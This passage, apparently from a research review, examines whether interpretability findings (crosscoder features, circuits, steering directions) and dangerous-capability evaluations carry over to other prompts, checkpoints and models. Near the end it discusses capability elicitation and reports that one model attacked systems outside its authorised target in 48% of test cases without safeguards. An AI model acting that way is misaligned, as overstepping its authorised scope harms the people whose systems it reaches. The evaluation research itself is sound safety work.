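Equal lengths give a score of 0.5. If the chat length is 2 and the base length is 0.1, the score is 0.975, and the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which a feature can falsely appear to be new in the chat model. The original training method penalizes each feature by f × (base length + chat length), where f is the feature's activation and the lengths are those of its directions in the two models. This penalty is meant to keep the number of features in use low. When a feature is weaker in the base model, removing its base direction may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The feature then looks new even though both models have it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

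In the other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose the feature's strength and both its lengths are 1. The training penalty for one shared feature is then 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept is also 1 + 1 = 2, so training does not favour the shared description.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues checked how well the direction of each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the features that the original method labelled new failed the check. They recommend BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features and does not penalize length, so a concept split into two features takes up two of those places instead of one. Most of the features that BatchTopK labelled new passed the check, including ones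 for refusal and for false statements by the user.

The crosscoder still misses much of what fine-tuning changes. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers, which changed its output, and then measured how much of that change they could undo by adding features from the crosscoder. Adding all the features undid 78% of the change near the start of a response but only 59% over the whole response. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the change as the features did. A crosscoder also doesn't show whether a feature is new or is an old one that has started to respond to different text.

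Researchers have also applied crosscoders to pretraining. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints and found that crosscoders trained on checkpoints further apart had more features that never became active. *Learning to Read Out* fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once, so a feature keeps the same index while its direction and strength change.

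A developer could use such a comparison to decide which findings to recheck, starting with circuits that read or write features that have changed between the two checkpoints. Minder and colleagues did not test crosscoders for this purpose, and unchanged features would not show that a circuit is intact, because its connections can change while its features stay the same. If a circuit has already been mapped, it is simpler to rerun the original heads in the new checkpoint, as Prakash and colleagues did. If those heads no longer perform the task, the developer can then search for others that carry out the same algorithm. A crosscoder is more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to test, but only on the kinds of text used to train it. One trained on web pages and ordinary chats could miss a change that affects only other kinds of prompts.

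## Does a circuit found on test prompts explain the model in use?

A circuit finding can fail when a model is in use, even though the weights haven't changed, because researchers established it only on the prompts they chose. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It copies the first to a hidden unit and from there to the output, and the second has no effect. A researcher tests the network only with both inputs at 0 and both at 1, and concludes that it copies the second input. Her explanation gives the right output in both tests. It also passes an intervention test, because setting the hidden unit to 1 while both inputs are 0 changes the output to 1, as she predicted. But when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the network outputs 1, while her explanation predicts 0.

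If she limited her claim to cases where the inputs are equal, all its predictions would be correct, but she would still be wrong about the cause. Testing more inputs helps, but for any finite set of tests we can describe another network that matches the first on all of them and differs on the next input. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that choosing among explanations that fit the data equally well depends on assumptions researchers rarely check.

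The indirect-object sentences have this weakness. The name that occurs twice is always the giver's, so the rules "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that is not the giver's" give the same answer for every sentence.

### The indirect-object circuit on altered sentences

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separated the two rules by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the published algorithm has no reason to prefer Mary. Another version also says that Mary sat on a bench, so her name occurs three times. The researchers ran GPT-2 small and its published circuit on 200 sentences of each kind and recorded the logit differences:

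| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse on the altered sentences, as one would expect from the algorithm. The original circuit did only slightly worse, and on sentences with three Marys it favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did.

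Mean ablation of everything outside the circuit causes this. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information from only one place in the sentence, John's second mention. With the other paths ablated, the circuit cannot detect that Mary's name is also repeated, so it always suppresses John. Head 8.6, one of the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject.

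They then restored the connections through which Mary's later mentions reach these heads. Each extra mention required 10 connections, so the circuit grew from 110 to 120 and then 130. This lowered the circuit's score to 77% and 79% of the full model's, a much better match than before. When they used path patching to search for circuits on the altered sentences, they found the same 26 heads and needed no others.

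The list of heads therefore transferred completely, and the diagram of connections transferred with additions, but the algorithm needs more revision. GPT-2 small receives competing signals to suppress each name, and it does better when Mary comes first. The researchers traced this to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The rule about discarding the repeated name doesn't predict this effect.

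Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Their conclusion is fair for the attention heads, but the new sentences differ from the old ones only by a short insertion or two. A faithfulness score of 1 means a perfect match, so a higher score is an error even though it looks like success. The original circuit scored 2.59 on sentences that mention Mary three times, which is further from a perfect match than zero.

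### Transfer between versions of a task

A wider comparison had less favourable results. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between versions of a task in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, saying which object is in a given box (entity binding), adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. The versions differed in complexity, wording or subject matter. For instance, one version of the indirect-object task has three people, and another calls its people Person X and Person Y. They tested each model only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

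For each version, they estimated how much every connection mattered on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% as the circuit. To test whether the circuit from version A transferred to version B, they ran it on 200 new prompts from B and calculated:

shortfall = (faithfulness of B's own circuit on B) − (faithfulness of A's circuit on B)

Transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than chance variation between samples of test prompts could explain. If B's own circuit scored 0.90, A's scored 0.70 and the allowance for chance was 0.05, the shortfall of 0.20 would count as a failure. They compared only versions that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs:

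| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. This rate mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. The pairs are also not independent, because the researchers compared each circuit with several others. For example, asking about each of the first eight objects in a list produces eight circuits but 28 pairs. The criterion depends on how much scores vary by chance, so even a small shortfall counts as a failure if the scores are stable enough.

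Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for finding the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved further apart. Studying only questions about the first object would therefore give a poor explanation of how the model answers questions about the others.

Even a circuit that scores well on varied prompts can combine two mechanisms, and a researcher who interpreted such a circuit as one algorithm would be wrong. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12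 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 70% were in only one and 2% were in neither.

To fix this, they group prompts on which the same connections seem to matter, then find a circuit for each group. This resembles the method van Eersel and colleagues recommended for finding groups of people who respond alike. Grouping the prompts this way separated the two versions in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, different groups' circuits clearly worked on different versions. The same was true of randomly formed groups in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it mainly detects large differences.

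### Different circuits, one mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about a narrower change in the prompts. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the text. The model reads five random words, a sixth, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must supply the sixth. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the training data. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from each of four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times, producing 75 circuits.

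The circuits looked different. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37 in their connections, on the measure that Tigges and colleagues used. But circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. To find out whether the differences affected what the circuits did, the researchers:

1. kept only the connections that appeared in all five conditions
2. added the connections that appeared for one band alone, such as rare words
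3. measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

If rare words had their own mechanism, the added connections should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The ratio was lowest in the smallest model, at 0.81, but that model was poor at the task to begin with.

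Another experiment swapped activations between prompts with common words and prompts with rare words. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same word-frequency band.

They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms where two exist. They trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the network should copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Ablations in six of these networks had already shown that the two rules depended on different components. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a ratio of −0.06. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule.

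The two papers' results are compatible because the papers changed different things. Using rarer words doesn't change the required computation, but adding a third person or asking about the eighth box may change it. The papers agree where their tasks are most alike. All nine sequence-completion pairs in Rai and colleagues' study transferred both ways, and that task also requires copying from earlier text.

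These studies suggest different explanations for a circuit that transfers in only one direction. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. A criterion like the one Rai and colleagues used might count this as transfer in one direction only. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the gap to the search keeping more connections for rare words, and its other tests give little sign of a second mechanism. A circuit can therefore fail on new prompts even when the mechanism is the same, because the search left out connections that the mechanism uses. The entity-binding circuit in the mixing experiment was incomplete even on its own task, where its faithfulness was only 0.60.

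The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence that models use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. Rai and colleagues say that one mechanism may include the other in such cases. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, which would be stronger if swapping tests like those on the Pythia models supported it. If a set of connections does not reproduce the behaviour on users' prompts, why it fails matters less to someone who wants to monitor or edit that set, because it is a poor guide to the behaviour in either case.

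### When other components take over

Ablation can also give different results on two kinds of prompt even when the circuit is the same on both, because other components may compensate for the disabled one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues credit McGrath and colleagues (2023) with discovering this effect, known as self-repair or the hydra effect.

Suppose a name mover contributes the same amount to the logit difference on test prompts and on users' prompts, but the backup heads respond more strongly on users' prompts:

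| | Test prompts | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover's direct contribution | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Extra contribution from backups after ablation | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Fall in the logit difference | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The ablations alone would make the head seem five times as important on test prompts. A researcher can detect this error by measuring the head's direct effect on the output with path patching. If the direct effect is the same on both kinds of prompt but the total effect differs, the head's role has transferred and the backups compensate differently. She can also ablate the backups together with the head.

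However, a developer who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know the total effect. An ablation that stops a model from repeating names on test prompts may do little on users' prompts if backups take over there. A circuit that leaves out the backups may match the intact model well and still wrongly predict the ablation's effect on users' prompts.

Some networks have several routes to the same answer that are all active before any ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that Llama-2 7B has parallel paths that write the same answer during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the text. If either of two routes is enough, an automated search that removes one connection at a time will discard the first route it tests, because the other still works, and must then keep the other. A slight change in the prompts can lead the search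 to keep the discarded route instead, so it returns a different circuit even though the network computes the answer in the same way.

### How much circuit discovery varies

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for a circuit three times in each condition, each time using a fresh sample of words from the same frequency band. In the smallest Pythia model, 68% to 73% of connections appeared in all three circuits, but in the largest only 21% to 27% did. Yet the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's test prompts, with 99.0% to 101.7% of the accuracy they had on their own.

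The connections that seemed specific to one band were the least stable. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of the connections common to every band. A researcher who ran only one search per band could easily have mistaken chance differences for specialisation. Keeping only the connections found in most searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The searches took about 736 GPU hours in total, which helps explain why few studies repeat them.

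These figures come from one search method, one family of models and a copying task, so the variation elsewhere could be larger or smaller. They still give some idea of how to interpret the failures between versions of a task. Rai and colleagues' criterion allows for chance in the choice of test prompts but not for variation between searches. Repeated searches in Pythia produced circuits that transferred almost perfectly to each other's prompts, so this omission probably doesn't explain a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, though it could account for some of the smaller shortfalls.

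The scoring method can also hide failures. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections shared by all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and 85 in the largest. A circuit tested this way on new prompts may appear to transfer because the rejected connections raise its accuracy.

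### Certified tests of causal claims

Chance also affects the scores themselves, especially when researchers look at the results as they come in and stop once these are good enough. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to report such scores with guaranteed margins of error. The researcher first states which prompts and which interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. If she fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard margin is:

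margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted risk that the true average lies outside the margin. With δ at 0.05 and 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.03. This guarantee fails if she keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable. A version that stays valid however often she checks has a margin of about 0.07 after 2,000 tests.

Asiaee narrows the margin with a betting method. For each possible value of the true average, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the method rules out a value once its gambler does this. When the scores vary little, the method rules out wrong values quickly. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it reduced the margin after 2,000 tests from about 0.07 to about 0.005.

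A researcher may also test mostly the interventions where she suspects the explanation will fail, provided that she reweights the results to match the mix of interventions that the claim covers. In Asiaee's experiments, this sampling was better for finding failures than for confirming a high score, because it could roughly double the number of tests needed to confirm one.

The experiments on GPT-2 small restored activations from a normal prompt in a corrupted one and measured how much of the right answer's advantage returned. A circuit of 13 heads passed the 95% recovery threshold after 357 tests, but a circuit of only three heads also passed after 840. The certificates are sound, but they don't show which circuit better explains the mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate and cannot establish that the chosen score captures the real causal structure. The mistaken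 explanation of the two-input network would receive a perfect certificate if the inputs were always equal.

The scoring rule can also hide an error. Asiaee's recovery score counts anything above 1 as exactly 1. The same rule would give the original indirect-object circuit a perfect score on sentences with three Marys, where its faithfulness is 2.59. A score based on the size of the gap between circuit and model would avoid this.

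A certificate also holds only for the stated tests. Asiaee simplified a network that classifies handwritten digits and compared the simplified versions with the original while swapping hidden activations between images. One version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each activation had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was one in two.

To show that a circuit explains a model in use, a researcher would therefore have to draw her tests from users' prompts, or reweight her results to match them, and include any text the harness adds. This is hard mainly because standard circuit tests need a known right answer for each prompt and a corrupted version with the same number of tokens. Researchers can generate both automatically from templates, but not from ordinary messages. She could select messages that resemble a template, such as those in which one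 named person gives something to another, but her results would then apply only to those messages.

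## Can a finding be carried to another model by a learned mapping?

A researcher who has found a circuit in one model could avoid searching for it again in a second by learning a mapping between the parts of the two models. She would fit the mapping on other tasks or on ordinary text, then use it to predict which parts of the second model form the circuit. If adding a certain direction to the first model's activations changes its behaviour, the mapping could also supply the equivalent direction for the second.

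Using a learned mapping to carry a finding to another model is an inductive argument, because it assumes that a correspondence found on some tasks or texts will also hold for the finding. But it rests on better evidence than a count of models that share the finding, because it uses measurements of the target model itself.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use a small model's circuit to predict a larger model's. Their components are whole attention heads and MLPs, of which the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 528 and the 3-billion one has 700. The method has five steps:

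1. Estimate how important each component of the small model is for a task.
2. Multiply these scores by an alignment matrix, which has a row for each source component and a column for each target component. This gives a predicted score for every component of the large model.
3. Convert each predicted score into a gate between 0 and 1.
4. Run the large model on a corrupted prompt, but move each component's activation towards its value on the normal prompt. A gate of 1 moves it all the way and a gate of 0 leaves it alone.
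5. Compare the output with the normal output, and adjust the matrix to bring them closer.

Suppose the small model has two components, with scores of 1 and 0.5, and the large model has three. If the rows of the matrix are (2, −2, 1) and (2, 0, −2), the predicted scores are 3, −2 and 0, and the gates are about 0.95, 0.12 and 0.5. An activation that is 10 on the normal prompt and 2 on the corrupted one would become about 9.6 under the first gate, 3 under the second and 6 under the third.

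Training adjusts the matrix to minimise:

loss = (divergence between the normal and gated outputs) + λ × (average gate)

The first term is the faithfulness loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Setting every gate to 1 would reduce it to zero but would also select the whole model. The second term, a sparsity penalty with strength λ, discourages this. Training the matrix doesn't require finding a circuit in the large model.

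The matrix has about 370,000 adjustable numbers. If researchers train and test it on the same task, it can learn good gates for that task almost regardless of the small model's scores, so the training amounts to a circuit search in the large model. Shao and colleagues' zero-shot test, in which they train the matrix on five tasks and test it on a sixth, is more informative.

They scored each circuit by keeping different shares of the top-ranked components, measuring faithfulness each time, and taking the area under the resulting curve. An untrained random matrix scored 0.25 on every task. These are the results for predicting the 3-billion-parameter model's circuits from the 1-billion one:

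| Task | Circuit found directly | Mapped circuit, zero-shot | Mapped after shuffling source scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Easier science questions | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Harder science questions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The mapped circuits averaged 0.44 across the six tasks and the directly found ones 0.38. The mapping's whole advantage comes from indirect objects, addition and subtraction, where the direct search did hardly better than chance. On the other three tasks, the direct circuits averaged 0.49 and the mapped ones 0.44.

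In Shao and colleagues' results, direct circuits scored higher in larger models, averaging 0.31 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.38 in the 3-billion one and 0.73 in the 8-billion one, although the first figure may come from a slightly different version of the search. These scores conflict with their suggestion that circuit searches give cleaner results in small models, which the mapping can then pass on.

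The zero-shot test is also easier than its name suggests, because all but one of the tested tasks had a close relative in the training data. The training tasks for addition included subtraction, and those for each set of science questions included the other set. The exception was the indirect-object task, where the mapped circuit scored 0.31. Still, shuffling the small model's scores lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.30, so the mapping does use information about which components matter in the small model. A fixed matrix that matched components by relative depth did no better than chance.

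### Where the mapping fails

The method did worse on most other pairs of models. The table gives zero-shot results, and the averages for Qwen2.5 leave out addition.

| Source and target | Indirect objects: direct | Indirect objects: mapped | All tasks: direct | All tasks: mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
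| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 1.42 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

In Qwen2.5, the direct search worked well, but the mapped circuits were barely better than chance. The GPT-2 result on indirect objects is the most discouraging, because the mapped circuit scored exactly the same as a random one even though the models are neighbouring sizes of one family and the circuit is the best-studied. The GPT-2 averages mean little, since GPT-2 small cannot do some of the other tasks. The best result is for indirect objects between the two larger Llama models, where the mapping did almost as well as the direct search.

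Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap in size grows. Some of their results fit this, but when the target was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the 1-billion source did better on average than the 3-billion one. A researcher could not have predicted from the sizes alone which mappings would work.

Their summary figures understate the failures. The figures give the mapped circuit's score as a percentage of the direct circuit's, which is 28% for multiple choice in the smallest Qwen2.5 pair, but a random matrix gets 23% by the same measure. Subtracting the random score of 0.25 from both scores gives (0.30 − 0.25) / (1.07 − 0.25), or about 6%.

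A more flexible mapping does not solve the problem. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised the average score on Llama from 0.38 to 0.50 for tasks in the training data, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 in the zero-shot test. Flexible maps were also a problem in the tests for shared algorithms, where they could fit almost any network.

### Moving a steering direction

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. To move a direction from model A to model B, researchers run both on the same texts and fit a linear map:

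activation in B ≈ M × (activation in A) + b

They then multiply the direction by M. Transferring a probe, a direction that detects a concept instead of changing it, requires the map from B to A. For example, if B stores the same quantity as A but at twice the size, a push of 1 in A corresponds to a push of 2 in B, but a probe that multiplies A's activation by 1 must multiply B's by 0.5 to give the same score.

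Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this on directions that make a model answer in another language. They moved directions between Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and counted how many of 163 answers came out in the intended language. Here are some of the results for the larger model:

| Language | Steered with its own direction | Steered with the 2B model's direction |
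|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Over all 20 languages, the larger model's own directions succeeded 32% of the time on average, and those borrowed from the smaller model 22%. In the smaller model, its own directions averaged 54% and those borrowed from the larger model 29%. The French result shows that a borrowed direction can work better than the target model's own if the target's own is poor, much as some mapped circuits work better than poor direct ones.

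Borrowed directions worked better for languages that are more common on the web. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on general web text, which probably contained too few examples of the rarer languages for the map to carry their directions over well. They also had weaker results when steering chat models to follow formatting instructions, and suspect this was because the map's training text lacked the special markers found in chats. The map could similarly fail to carry over a direction for a harmful behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary text. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) have also moved interventions between models for safety purposes, and Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, report that steering directions from small models can keep their effect in large ones.

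Chen and colleagues used only pairs of models from the same family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used learned maps to transfer probes and steering directions between newer models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from three developers. They fitted each map on 12,800 neutral texts and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in all six combinations of source and target. To compare steering directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

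The borrowed steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own. Borrowed probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing, and did better than the steering directions in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Even if a borrowed probe still detects a concept, the matching intervention may therefore fail to change it.

Sadeghi and Becker treat this as a tendency. Nine of their 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they set in advance, and all 12 involve the same three models. Some of the loss may also come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the two concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a useful control, which is to fit the map on some concepts, steer with others, and compare the result with a shuffled map.

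### Moving a whole set of features

A sparse autoencoder takes far more work to build than a single direction, so reusing one saves more. Chen and colleagues moved autoencoders from small models to larger ones by adding a map at each end. Without further training, the moved autoencoders performed poorly. The original autoencoder left 11% of the variation in GPT-2 small's activations unexplained, while the moved one left 39% unexplained in GPT-2 medium. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so an autoencoder moved from it can't describe everything in the larger model's activations.

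However, the moved autoencoder was a good starting point for training a new one. In the Pythia models, training from it took 30% to 50% less computation to reach high accuracy, including the computation needed to fit the map. Features that respond to the structure of a sentence moved fairly consistently, whereas features that respond to its meaning tended to move either very well or very badly. One feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same in GPT-2 medium but also had the opposite effect there, which the researchers could not explain. An intervention carried to another model may therefore have new effects as well as the intended one.

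Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, instead left the autoencoder in one model, Gemma 2 2B, and used its labelled features to search and steer others. They fitted a rotation between the models' activations on 500,000 pieces of text. To test steering, they chose ten concepts and measured how often each one appeared in a model's writing:

score = 100 × (share with steering − share without) / (1 − share without)

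If steering raised the share from 10% to 40%, the score would be 33. At the best strength for each concept, the mapped directions scored 24 in GPT-2 and 25 in Qwen2.5 3B, compared with less than 2 for random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B they scored 27 to 55 when applied at one layer and 85 when applied at five. Maps fitted by ordinary linear regression scored at most about 7, so a transfer may fail because of the choice of map rather than a difference between the models.

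### What the target has to supply

All these methods require some access to the target's internals, but they save different kinds of work:

| What the researcher moves | What she needs from the target | Work she avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit | Weights, to change activations and compute gradients on prompts for other tasks | A circuit search for the new task |
| A probe | Activations on ordinary text | Collecting labelled examples |
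| A steering direction | Activations on ordinary text, a way to change them, and tests of behaviour to set the strength | Collecting labelled examples |
| A set of features | Activations on a large amount of text | Some of the training, or most of the labelling |
| Nothing (she runs an automated circuit search) | Weights, and prompts for the task with corrupted versions | None |

Mapping a single direction to another model often takes more work than finding it there directly. Chen and colleagues calculated each language direction from 100 pairs of sentences, but fitted their map on 180,000 web documents, so anyone with access to the target model and 100 such pairs could find its direction with less work. Mapping is more useful for sets of features. Fitting a map between the two small Pythia models took about 1% of the computation needed to train a new autoencoder. Puri and colleagues estimate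 that their method reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100.

Whether a learned mapping saves compute in finding circuits depends on how many tasks share one matrix. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that training the matrix still requires many runs of the large model, and say that the saving comes from reusing it. Suppose a direct search uses 1,000 prompts and computes gradients five times for each. A single pass through the 55,280 prompts in their zero-shot training set for indirect objects would then take as much compute as about 11 direct searches. The more thorough searches in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* averaged about 10 GPU hours each in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Compared with searches like these, a mapping that found equally good circuits would need fewer tasks to save compute.

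Mappings partly avoid the extrapolator's circle, because the researcher can measure how the models correspond in general without first finding the circuit or direction in the target. But the results vary so much that a mapped finding is best treated as a hypothesis until she has tested it in the target. The test is usually short. She can apply the borrowed direction and read the target's answers, or keep only the predicted components and check whether the behaviour remains.

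A researcher learns little about the target model when a transferred direction fails. The smaller Gemma model's direction for Greek worked 4% of the time in the larger one, though the larger model's own direction worked 87% of the time. If a safety team transferred a direction for some dangerous behaviour and saw no effect, it could not conclude that the target lacked the behaviour.

### If automated analysis is cheap, is transfer needed?

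These results support the objection that researchers should simply rerun automated circuit discovery on every new model. In Qwen2.5 and the largest Llama model, direct searches found much better circuits than those the mappings predicted, and the two methods need similar access.

Trott's reply, that researchers would still need terms for comparing models, is a good reason to want a theory of generalisation, but a developer who only wants to know what is inside one model could accept it and still rerun the search. A stronger practical reply is that automated searches are not yet reliable. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the direct search found almost nothing on three of the six tasks, and a researcher without the mapped circuits might have concluded that no small circuit existed. Somebody also has to choose the behaviour and write the prompts before a search begins, so automation does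 not find mechanisms nobody thought to look for.

When a developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders can't use learned mappings or automated searches, because even a borrowed probe needs the model's activations as input. The developer could run the analysis and publish the results, or give auditors access to activations on chosen texts. That access would be enough to use a probe but not to study a circuit. Trott considers the related complaint that most developers do not release the seeds and checkpoints needed to study generalisation. He answers that this makes the question harder but no less important, and that filling the gap will probably take coordination between institutions. Until then, researchers can work with open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, but a map fitted between two open models does not connect either to a closed one.

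## Does a dangerous capability result hold for the next model or the deployed system?

Outsiders usually can't look inside a closed model, and even its developer rarely knows which circuit produces a dangerous capability. Capability evaluations therefore give the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record whether it succeeds. Evaluators may want to apply the result to a later checkpoint, a fine-tuned version, the developer's next model or the finished product. A success usually holds for these much more reliably than a failure does.

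### What a success and a failure establish

A single success shows that the tested system (the weights together with the harness, tools and amount of computation allowed) can do the task. The evaluator has to make sure that the success is genuine, for instance that the solution wasn't in the training data. A failure shows only that these prompts, tools and attempts did not bring the capability out, though others might. Evaluators call bringing out a capability "elicitation".

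Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was good enough. In their main example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory) in a security benchmark. With Project Naptime's new harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

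An evaluator worried only about misuse has an easier job, since she needs to elicit only as much capability as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. For example, evaluators may have a version of the model without safety training, which attackers lack. But this advantage mostly disappears if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

Even with perfect elicitation, a model that is capable of an attack can also fail every test run by chance. If it completes the attack in 5% of runs, the probability that ten runs all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once.

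The table sets out what each result implies for other systems:

| Target | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | Probably still capable | Further training may have added the capability |
| Fine-tuned version | Refusal training may hide the capability without removing it | Fine-tuning on relevant data may supply it |
| Next model, trained from scratch | Probably capable if it is stronger overall | Almost no evidence |
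| Deployed system | Filters may block it, or extra tools may make it easier | Better tools, more attempts or a way round the filters may reveal it |

In studies of circuits during training, the Pythia models rarely got worse at a task they had learned, which fits the expectation that later checkpoints will keep a dangerous capability. They could still lose it, because small transformers lost in-context learning when they were trained for long enough.

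An evaluator has to decide whether she is testing the weights or the deployed product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards around a released model can hide how capable it is. If the product fails a test because a filter blocked the answer, that doesn't show what a thief could do with the weights. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, is a better way to find out, but a success there doesn't show that an ordinary customer could get the same help.

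Other evaluations measure a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may attack something outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. This is encouraging about how Astra behaves in similar situations, but it isn't evidence that Astra is unable to carry out such an attack.

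### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

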